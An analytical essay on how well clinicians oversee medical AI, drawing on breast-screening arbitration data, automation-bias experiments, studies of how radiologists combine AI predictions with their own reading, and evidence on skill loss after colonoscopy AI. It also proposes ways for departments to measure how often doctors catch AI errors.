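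Every woman's scan went through two workflows. The human arm used the opinions of the scan's two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion but replaced the second reader's with that of the AI, which also drew boxes around suspicious areas. Across both arms, 8,732 cases needed arbitration, and 22 readers working in pairs decided them afresh. These readers had 3 to 36 years of experience and read an average of 6,000 examinations a year, but only one had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video about the AI and 100 cases showing its decision and the correct answer. For each case in the AI arm, a pair looked first at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round, then at the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes together.

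The pairs are therefore the overseers, and the output they check is the AI's recommendation to recall a woman, or flag.

### Cancers found at screening, between screenings and at the next one

Of the women in the study, 723 were diagnosed with cancer within the 39 months. In 352 of them, the cancer was screen-detected, meaning the NHS found it through the mammogram in the study. Another 136 had an interval cancer, which is found after a normal result but before the next screening, usually because of symptoms. The other 235 had a next-round cancer, which the next screening found about three years later. According to the NHS page *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, 8 of every 1,000 women screened are diagnosed with cancer, and about 3 of the rest develop an interval cancer.

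The screening programme had passed all the scans for interval and next-round cancers as normal, so an AI that flags one has picked out a woman whom the doctors sent home. Flagging these cancers only approximates finding patterns that humans cannot, though, because a reader may have overlooked a visible tumour, or noticed it and judged it harmless. Some fast-growing interval cancers may also not have existed when the woman had the scan, in which case a flag could be right only by luck or as a prediction of future disease.

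### What arbitration kept and what it removed

The table shows the share of women recalled in each group before and after arbitration. "Before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader, human or AI, flagged her for recall. "Kept" is the share of those recalls that remained after arbitration.

| | Human arm, before → after | Kept | AI arm, before → after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 100.0% → 92.6% | 93% | 99.1% → 92.3% | 93% |
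| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% → 5.9% | 38% | 32.4% → 8.8% | 27% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% → 5.5% | 43% | 34.0% → 8.1% | 24% |

Arbitration kept almost all recalls for screen-detected cancers in both arms, but in the AI arm it dropped about three quarters of the recalls for cancers found later (interval and next-round cancers). The AI arm had 124 of these recalls before arbitration and 31 after, compared with 51 and 21 in the human arm. The difference between the arms therefore fell from 73 to 10.

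Arbitrators also rejected most of the later cancers flagged in the human arm, so they don't reject such findings only when they come from a machine. They kept a larger share in the human arm (41%) than in the AI arm (25%), but the arms contain the same women, the numbers are small, and the additional cancers that the AI flagged may have been harder to see.

Arbitration is meant to spare healthy women needless tests, and it did this well. In the AI arm, it raised specificity (the share of women without cancer who were not recalled) from 88.2% to 96.8%. Among 44,879 women without cancer, false recalls fell by roughly 3,860, from about 5,300 to 1,440. Arbitration also removed 117 recalls of women with cancer, so it prevented about 33 false recalls for each cancer recall lost. In the human arm, specificity rose from 91.3% to 96.5%, and the ratio was about 42 to one. Losing a recall does not always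 mean losing a diagnosis, because further tests can miss a cancer too.

After arbitration, the AI arm met the study's main criterion: it was no worse than the human arm, by the researchers' standard, on both sensitivity and specificity. It recalled 49.2% of all the women with cancer, compared with 48.0% in the human arm. It would also have cut the number of human screening reads by 46%, though it needed 53% more arbitrations.

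These totals mix the AI's flags with the first reader's. Warren and colleagues also report how many women in each group had at least one AI box and how many of those flags the readers overruled. Combining these two figures shows how well people checked the AI itself.

| What the woman turned out to have | AI flags | Led to recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancer | 332 | 319 | 96% |
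| Interval or next-round cancer | 105 | 25 | 24% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 817 | 26% |

The catch rate was 74%, since readers overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 wrong flags. The acceptance rate was 96% for flags on screen-detected cancers and 24% for flags on later ones. (Both rates include some flags that skipped arbitration because the first reader agreed with the AI.) A correct flag on a later cancer was therefore no more likely to lead to a recall than a false alarm, 26% of which were accepted. With only 105 flags on later cancers, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 16% to 33%, so readers may have had a slight ability to pick out the correct ones that these figures don't show.

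The readers were being reasonable. Excluding screen-detected cancers, only one AI flag in 31 was right. A pair of readers who saw nothing suspicious on a scan had good reason to expect that the woman was healthy, and accepting every AI flag on such scans would have sent thousands of healthy women for tests.

### The 93 cancers that readers overruled

Readers overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer: 13 with screen-detected cancers, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. In Google's own account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI in these cases. The AI was right that these women should be recalled, but its reasons were not always good.

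Other specialists had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. In 24 of these women, the AI marked only the cancer. In 20, it marked the cancer but also drew boxes elsewhere, and in 4 women with more than one cancer, it found one and missed another. In the remaining 36, it did not mark the right place. A pair who examined the box, found normal tissue and rejected the flag had checked the AI's evidence correctly, even though the woman had cancer.

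Some of the AI's correct flags must be luck. It flagged 7% of healthy women, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers by chance. It flagged 105, so chance might explain about a quarter of them. The share could be higher, because the AI's boxes were often in the wrong place. It flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, but only 16% and 15% with a box in the right place.

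A larger study of the same AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Run on the scans of 115,973 women without human arbitration, the AI flagged 25% of interval cancers and 25% of next-round cancers. It marked the correct breast for 88% of the flagged interval cancers and the precise spot for 58%. For the flagged next-round cancers, the figures were 86% and 53%. Random marks would be in the correct breast only about half the time, so the AI was clearly detecting something. Some of its misplaced marks may also have been responses to real changes nearby.

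How accurately AI locates cancers also differs between products and patients. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps out with spotting, localizing interval breast cancers*, a University of Cambridge team found that another commercial AI detected nearly one in four interval cancers and located almost three quarters of those correctly. By contrast, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, describes ten interval cancers that an AI gave a raised score. The AI marked the wrong place in seven of them.

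That leaves at least 44 overruled cases in which the AI had marked the cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why readers still overruled it. One is that false boxes may have distracted them. The overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for cancer cases in general. Another is that 75% of the women in the overruled cases had earlier mammograms, compared with 51% of all women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. Readers could compare the new images with the earlier ones, which the AI could not do. If an area looked the same as it had three years before, they may reasonably have taken it as harmless.

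The AI also showed the readers only boxes, with no score or indication of the type of abnormality, so a borderline flag looked the same as a confident one. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it was unreliable when earlier images were available.

### How many later cancers were visible in hindsight

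Screening programmes often ask radiologists to look again at the "normal" scan of a woman who later developed cancer. Some of these cancers were visible on the earlier scan, so as a group they are not a clean example of something humans cannot find. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) summarises many reviews and concludes that readers had missed about 20–25% of interval cancers (those found between screenings), while most had not been visible. A third group had minimal signs, which a careful reader might notice without thinking they justified a recall.

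Four more recent reviews had similar results. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) examined Swedish cases, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined Swiss ones. The other two are Norwegian and used tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examined interval cancers, and *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024) examined mainly next-round cancers.

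| Review | Cancers | Missed | Minimal signs | Nothing visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues | 429 interval | 13% | 26% | 61% |
| Subelack and colleagues | 119 interval | 31% (one category) | – | 69% |
| Moshina and colleagues, 2026 | 46 interval | 17% | 41% | 41% |
| Moshina and colleagues, 2024 | 91 next-round | 19% | 31% | 51% |

About 30% to 60% of these cancers had left some sign on the earlier scan, but the figures depend heavily on the method. Houssami and Hunter point out that reviewers tend to find more when they know that every scan comes from a woman with cancer. The Swiss team reduced this bias by mixing in 90 normal scans and hiding the location of the cancers.

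The 2024 Norwegian review shows how hindsight can mislead. Its five radiologists first read the scans without knowing which women had developed cancer. At least two of the five marked something on 43% of the scans that preceded a cancer found at the next screening round, and on 48% of the scans from women who stayed healthy. Many breasts contain small irregularities, and one looks like an early cancer once a reviewer knows that a cancer grew there.

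AI systems did best on the later cancers that people could also see. In the Swedish review, the AI gave its highest risk score to 143 scans, and the radiologists could see at least minimal signs of cancer on 96 of them. In the 2026 Norwegian review, the AI marked the right place for 16 cancers, and the radiologists could see signs of 15 of them. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), which covers 148 interval cancers in the United States, also found that an AI located visible types more accurately than invisible ones. These studies involved different AI systems and different women, so they don't show how many of the 93 overruled cancers were visible. But they suggest that many of the AI's correctly placed boxes on later cancers marked faint signs that a person could see.

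However, readers can notice a sign of cancer and still not identify the cancer. Of the 37 interval cancers that the Swiss reviewers thought worth investigating, the original readers had already discussed 23 in a consensus meeting. They had sent 15 of the women for further tests, including some biopsies, without finding the cancer. The hard part in such cases is telling an early cancer from the many harmless irregularities that resemble it. If an AI can do this better than people, a reader won't gain the same ability just by being shown the spot.

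### How far the comparison supports the rule

The NHS study appears to support the everyday rule, but part of the gap it found comes from how the cancers were grouped. Readers accepted 96% of the AI's flags on cancers that doctors had found themselves and 24% of its flags on cancers that doctors had not. Cancers in the first group count as screen-detected because earlier NHS readers had looked at the scan and recalled the woman. When the pairs of readers in the study recalled the same woman, they were agreeing with colleagues who had similar training and had seen much the same images. The earlier readers had not recalled the women whose cancers were found later, and the pairs mostly didn't recall them either. Two panels with the same habits would produce a gap like this even with no AI to check, and a similar gap did appear in the study's human arm.

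The result is therefore good evidence that human arbitrators filter out most of what an AI adds on later cancers, but weaker evidence about why. A better test would classify each cancer by whether independent radiologists could see it without knowing the outcome, then compare how often arbitrators accept AI flags on visible and invisible cancers.

Distrust of AI might be part of the cause, and evidence from routine care suggests that it can be. In a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists, and a consensus discussion decided whom to recall. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that 14.2% of women flagged by a radiologist were recalled, compared with 4.6% of those flagged by the AI. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's. Recalling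 only the most suspicious cases would itself raise the share of recalled women who have cancer. But multiplying the two percentages shows that about 1.0% of the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis, against 0.5% of the radiologists', so the AI's flags received less attention even though they deserved at least as much.

Other AI systems and departments have had different results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes adding an AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women in Germany. The AI sent 861 extra cases to the consensus meeting, which led to 149 extra recalls and the detection of 10 extra cancers. Human checkers there accepted a useful number of findings that neither reader had made. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a deployment in which an AI flagged 1,135 scans that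 radiologists had passed. Only one woman was recalled, and she did not have cancer. The other flags may all have been false alarms, but a panel that rejects nearly all of them can't find out without following the women for years.

The readers in the NHS study also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and people may read differently in such conditions. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI help flagged 59% of a set of scans in a study, but only 34% of the same scans were flagged in real screening. Half of the women in that set had cancer, which probably made the study readers more suspicious. The effect should be smaller in the NHS study, which used a realistic mix in which 93% of arbitrated cases were healthy. If the NHS readers did flag more than they would in real screening, real arbitrators would reject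 even more of the AI's flags on later cancers than the study suggests.

### What a screening service could change

The simplest changes would give arbitrators better evidence. Warren and colleagues suggest showing how confident the AI is in each box and what kind of abnormality it has marked, reducing false boxes, and having the AI compare the scan with earlier ones. Readers could also regularly be told what happened to the women whose flags they accepted or overruled. These changes might help with cancers that have left faint signs, but probably not with those where people can see nothing.

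A service could also adjust the threshold at which the AI flags a scan. A higher threshold would give arbitrators fewer false alarms to review but would also miss some cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, concludes that whether AI raises or lowers recall rates seems to depend on this threshold and on how a service settles disagreements. Warren and colleagues mention the more radical option of recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident.

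Another option is to follow up women whose AI flags were overruled. In the NHS study, readers overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women and on 80 who went on to have an interval or next-round cancer. About 3.4% of this group developed a later cancer, roughly four times the 0.8% among all women without a screen-detected cancer. That is too low to justify recalling all of them in the usual way, but it might justify an earlier repeat mammogram or a different type of scan. If the scan covered the whole breast, it would also matter less if the AI's box was in the wrong place. Following up the whole group would mean extra imaging for about 5% of the women screened, or 30 women for each later cancer among them, and the imaging might still miss some of those cancers.

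Before changing real care, a service could test a new display on archived scans with known outcomes, as Warren and colleagues did. It would randomly assign arbitration pairs to the old or new display, then compare the catch rate and the acceptance rate for later cancers. If the acceptance rate rose and the catch rate fell by as much, readers would only have become more willing to accept flags. The service would also need to count separately the flags that marked the right place.

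In live screening, finding more cancers would be encouraging but not decisive, because finding more slow-growing cancers may do little to help the women who have them. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly, while four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A fall in interval cancers, the ones that screening failed to catch in time, would be better evidence.

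Such a fall in interval cancers would be hard to detect. Even if arbitrators had kept every recall for an interval cancer in the AI arm, and every recall had led to a diagnosis, interval cancers would have fallen by only about a quarter. With 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a trial would need roughly 117,000 women in each group, followed for about three years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of one fifth. Few services could run a trial that large alone. The radiologist Fiona Gilbert, quoted by O'Hare for Imperial College London, says the arbitration results will help inform EDITH, a UK trial comparing several AI tools across 30 sites.

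A service would also have to make sure that the AI had not changed. When Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system silently alongside live screening at two services, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team had set the system's recall threshold on scans from years earlier, and had to adjust it after about two weeks. A similar shift during a trial could easily be mistaken for an effect of the new display.

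Individual services can still collect a more direct measure. The NHS already asks them to classify and monitor interval cancers (*Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*). Reviewers could also record whether the AI had marked where the cancer appeared, and whether arbitrators had overruled it. If a change works, people should dismiss fewer cancers that the AI marked correctly, without recalling many more healthy women.

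## Comparing overseers: whether more skilled doctors catch more AI errors

The breast screening study kept the same readers and varied the cancers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did the reverse by showing the same errors to 27 radiologists of different skill. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

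The table adds each group's average experience of reading mammograms, from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Number | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
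| Very experienced | 5 | 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A reader who gives the right category when the AI suggests it has accepted the suggestion, so the fourth column shows the acceptance rate. A reader who gives the right category despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected it, so the last column shows the lowest the catch rate could be. (The true rate may be higher, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category.)

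The more experienced readers therefore caught more errors without rejecting more right suggestions, as the everyday rule predicts. But even the very experienced readers gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced readers rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and possibly not many more of the wrong ones, in which case they could hardly tell the two apart. The trend depends heavily on the five very experienced readers, since the other two groups were close to beginners.

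Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record how these radiologists read the mammograms without any suggestion. The two columns of results also come from different mammograms. Someone with five months' practice might have got several of the 12 wrong anyway, so part of the gap between the columns may have nothing to do with the AI. Without unaided readings, the study also has no measure of the radiologists' ability to do the task, so experience has to stand in for it.

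*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, points out further limits: the AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. These differences could have biased the result in either direction. Readers who noticed several bad suggestions may have become more suspicious than they would be at work, but they may also have taken less care than with real patients. The invented errors could also have been easier or harder to spot than those of a real system.

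A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with the false marks on the screen. The rates were 60% and 47% for moderately experienced readers, and 63% in both cases for very experienced readers.

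The three groups did about equally well alone on these scans, but the AI swayed some much more than others. One possible reason is confidence, since people who don't trust their own right answer will give it up easily. In the mammography study, inexperienced readers typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. However, each percentage for the aneurysm scans comes from only 30 ratings, all of false alarms, so a reader who ignored the AI would have resisted the false marks just as well as the very experienced group did.

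### Errors that people could have avoided alone

Psychologists first described automation bias in research on aviation. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion, as in the mammography experiment, or to overlook something because the machine did not point it out.

Sánchez describes a test of the second kind, in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The same readers worked under both conditions, so lack of skill can't explain the difference. The fall is large, although the study had few readers and its cases included far more AI errors than normal screening would.

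Nurses show a similar pattern. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes experiments in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated from 1 to 10 how worried they were about each patient. Some worked without AI. Others saw an AI's percentage estimate that the patient would need emergency attention, AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or both.

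Participants performed 53% to 67% better with the AI's predictions than without them when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These figures describe the extremes, so they don't show whether the AI would help or harm on an ordinary ward, where very misleading predictions may be rare. But the AI did poorly on some cases that nurses working alone found easy, and its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge those too. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

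Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not think participants were lazy or consciously handed the decision to the AI. A nurse who has just read "low risk" may interpret a slowly rising heart rate differently from one who sees the chart alone. The experiment included only a dozen licensed nurses, so it is a weak test of whether the nurses resisted bad predictions better than students did.

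Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### Gaining from AI and catching its errors

Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and found no reliable sign that either experienced or weaker doctors gained more from AI. Experienced doctors might gain more if they resist bad suggestions better, while weaker doctors might gain more because they have more mistakes to correct. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who improved with the AI, whether separately or together. Accuracy without the AI, which they measured on separate cases to avoid regression to the mean, did not predict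 it either.

Yu and colleagues measured how much doctors benefited from AI, not what share of its errors they caught, so their result does not contradict the mammography experiment. The doctor who benefits more need not be the one who catches more errors, as an invented example shows. Two doctors answer the same 100 yes/no questions with help from an AI that is right on 85 of them.

| | Less skilled doctor | More skilled doctor |
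|---|---|---|
| Right answers alone | 70 | 85 |
| Own mistakes corrected thanks to the AI | 12 | 6 |
| Right answers given up because of the AI | 7 | 1 |
| Right answers with the AI | 75 | 90 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected, out of 15 | 2 | 9 |
| Right AI answers accepted, out of 85 | 73 | 81 |

Both doctors gain five points with the AI's help, but the more skilled one catches 60% of the AI's errors and the other only 13%. The skilled doctor is misled less often but also has fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, and these two effects cancel out. A study that measured only gains would miss the difference in how well the two doctors catch errors.

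Yu and colleagues also found that radiologists who were more accurate alone generally remained more accurate with the AI. How much the AI helped depended on how accurate it was on the case at hand. The researchers measured error as the difference, in percentage points, between the predicted probability of a finding and the correct one. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points when the AI was off by less than 20 points, but increased it by an average of 16.8 points when the AI was off by more than 80. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

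The same data could test the everyday rule more directly by comparing how much worse strong and weak radiologists did when the AI was badly wrong. The AI was off by more than 80 points in only 371 assessments, fewer than three per radiologist, so the comparison would have to include smaller errors.

The 2024 result also doesn't settle whether ability predicts benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed all 227 radiologists in the experiment that Yu and colleagues drew on. It counted whether each judgement fell on the correct side of 50%, rather than measuring the distance between probabilities. Radiologists one standard deviation more accurate than average gained 0.34 percentage points less from the AI, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

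Martin then accounted for calibration, meaning how closely radiologists' average confidence matched their accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less (p = 0.005). Among those with similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Both differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points, but neither was statistically significant in a group of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu's sample.

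The calibration result makes sense for oversight, because people who know how often they are right can better judge when to defer to the AI. But the result is about how much doctors benefit from AI. To learn whether well-calibrated doctors catch more errors, researchers would have to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

### How radiologists combine the AI's view with their own

The experiment behind both analyses suggests why even good advice may bring little benefit. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. On the two broad types of finding covered by the main results, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.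 An ideal combination of its predictions and a radiologist's own judgement would have scored 0.88.

Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, did improve the radiologists' judgements.

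Agarwal and colleagues describe how people combine the two sources with a simple equation:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(AI's evidence).

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the likelihood of its prediction if the finding is present divided by the likelihood of that prediction if the finding is absent. An ideal reader would set both weights, *d* and *b*, to 1 and count only evidence that adds to what they already know.

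The radiologists departed from this ideal. In the model that best fitted their answers, they gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose one patient in five has a certain finding, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a hazy patch that is four times as likely in patients with the finding, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. The AI also gives 50%, but it has detected the same patch, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%. If the radiologist still treats it as independent but gives it a weight of only 0.26, the answer is about 59%.

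In this case, underweighting the AI limits the error from counting the patch twice, but it wastes useful information when the AI has detected something the radiologist missed.

Double counting can move people in the wrong direction. If the AI had given 30% for the same patient, the radiologist might have had reason to become less sure, since the AI had analysed the same patch and treated it as weaker evidence. But 30% is still above the usual 20%, so a radiologist who treated it as separate evidence would become more sure. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would point radiologists the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments.

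Radiologists gave an AI too little weight in this experiment but made errors by following one in the mammography experiment. These results are compatible, because people who give an AI too little weight on average will still move towards its answer when it is wrong. The displays also differed, since one gave probabilities and the other a single category.

All these results depend on what counted as the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, to estimate the probability of each finding. A finding counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. The researchers chose this method because many of the findings have no definitive test, and patients usually have further tests only if a doctor already suspects something. Other definitions, such as a 30% threshold, led to similar conclusions.

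"Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the specialists, so anything the AI detected that all five had missed would count as an error. This makes the experiment a reasonable test of substitution, but it can't show how well people check findings that specialists miss. The panel also had the clinical histories, which makes its standard harder for the AI to match and may favour radiologists who had them too.

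### Disagreement with AI in a working hospital

Hospital records can show what doctors do over years, whereas experiments last hours or weeks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off.

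The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. We can't tell which from the records, because they show whether the radiologists agreed with the AI but not who was right. If more than 12% of the flags in the second year were false alarms, the radiologists must have accepted some of them.

Some radiologists rejected about half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none, with no clear link to experience. Radiologists who opened a moderate share of the AI's alerts, by moving the cursor over them, agreed with 91% of the positive findings. Those who rarely opened alerts and those who often did both agreed with 81%. The radiologists who rarely opened alerts may have mostly ignored the AI, while those who often did may have examined its findings critically, so the same rate of disagreement can come from different kinds of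 oversight.

### Whether the skill lasts

Even if skilled doctors are better overseers, they may not stay skilled once an AI does much of the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in the 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a process because they consider the machine more reliable than the operator, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use. The failures are also likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before to handle them, despite having less practice.

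Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. The very experienced readers in the mammography study had probably also learned mostly without AI. If that is why they caught more errors, a radiologist who spends the next 11 years reading with AI may not become as good a checker.

The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, this raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

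In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined how experienced doctors performed without such a system after they had started using it. Sánchez reports that the study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

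The researchers did not assign AI use at random. Once the system was available, the patients who had colonoscopies without it may have differed from earlier patients, and detection may have been falling for other reasons. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to prompts. In that case, a reminder might help more than retraining.

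Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other direct evidence of skill loss among doctors who had used AI. This suggests that there was still little evidence, although the search was not exhaustive because one person chose the studies. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them examine similar patients without AI.

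The colonoscopy study measured doctors' ability to do the task but didn't test whether they also became worse at checking the AI. A trial could test this by showing both groups recorded procedures in which the AI misses some growths and marks harmless folds as suspicious. If regular AI users did worse without the AI but caught as many of its errors as the other group, skill loss would matter mainly when the AI was unavailable.

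### What a department can do

The simplest precaution is for doctors to record their own reading before they see the AI's. This gives them practice and a chance to form an independent view. It also lets the department see how well they do alone and what they change afterward.

People may still use the AI's answer poorly after recording their own reading first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists judged mammograms before seeing an AI's assessment. Their reasons for then changing the category were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, one group also read every X-ray alone before reading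 it again with the AI, and the estimates of underweighting and double counting include that group's answers.

A department therefore also needs a rule for disagreements. It could require a doctor who switches to the AI's answer to point to something in the image that justifies the change, or send the case to another doctor who has seen neither answer. Software could instead combine the doctor's probability with the AI's, allowing for the overlap between them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that doctors might then adjust what they report to influence the result.

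A hospital department can test whether doctors catch AI errors by planting some in their normal workload, much as airport security adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The department could mix in archived scans with known outcomes, some with a correct AI output and some with a wrong one, and remove them before they reach any patient's record. The wrong outputs should be mistakes the current AI has made, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. Including correct outputs also lets the department measure how often doctors accept them.

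The planted errors should be rare enough that doctors don't start expecting them, which makes measurement slow. A doctor who reads 6,000 scans a year, with one planted error per hundred scans, would see 60 planted errors. If that doctor caught half of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. It would take about 93 planted errors each, or roughly a year and a half, to reliably tell a doctor who catches 50% of errors from one who catches 70%. A department would get a useful figure for the whole team much sooner.

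Researchers could also use planted errors to test other safeguards. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, lists several that Dratsch suggests, including showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These are worth testing before anyone relies on them. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw the AI's probabilities after studying 50 examples of its output, but still combined them badly with their own views. Sánchez also describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given a language model's advice with errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given advice without planted errors. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

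Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Keeping up unaided skill is harder when the AI works during the procedure itself. A radiologist can read a scan alone and then turn on the AI, so the patient gets the benefit of both, but a doctor who performs a colonoscopy without AI may miss growths that the system would have marked. Practising on recorded procedures would avoid that risk, but it would not exercise the skill of steering the camera to where a growth might be hidden. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, so a department would need to keep measuring unaided detection and increase practice if detection fell.

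## Comparing tasks: where people outperform the AI and where they do not

The radiologists in these experiments differed in skill, but all of them could read a scan. Ability varies more between tasks. For example, people beat some AI systems at identifying birds from photographs but do little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews. If the everyday rule holds, people should improve an AI's work more on the tasks they do well.

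*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

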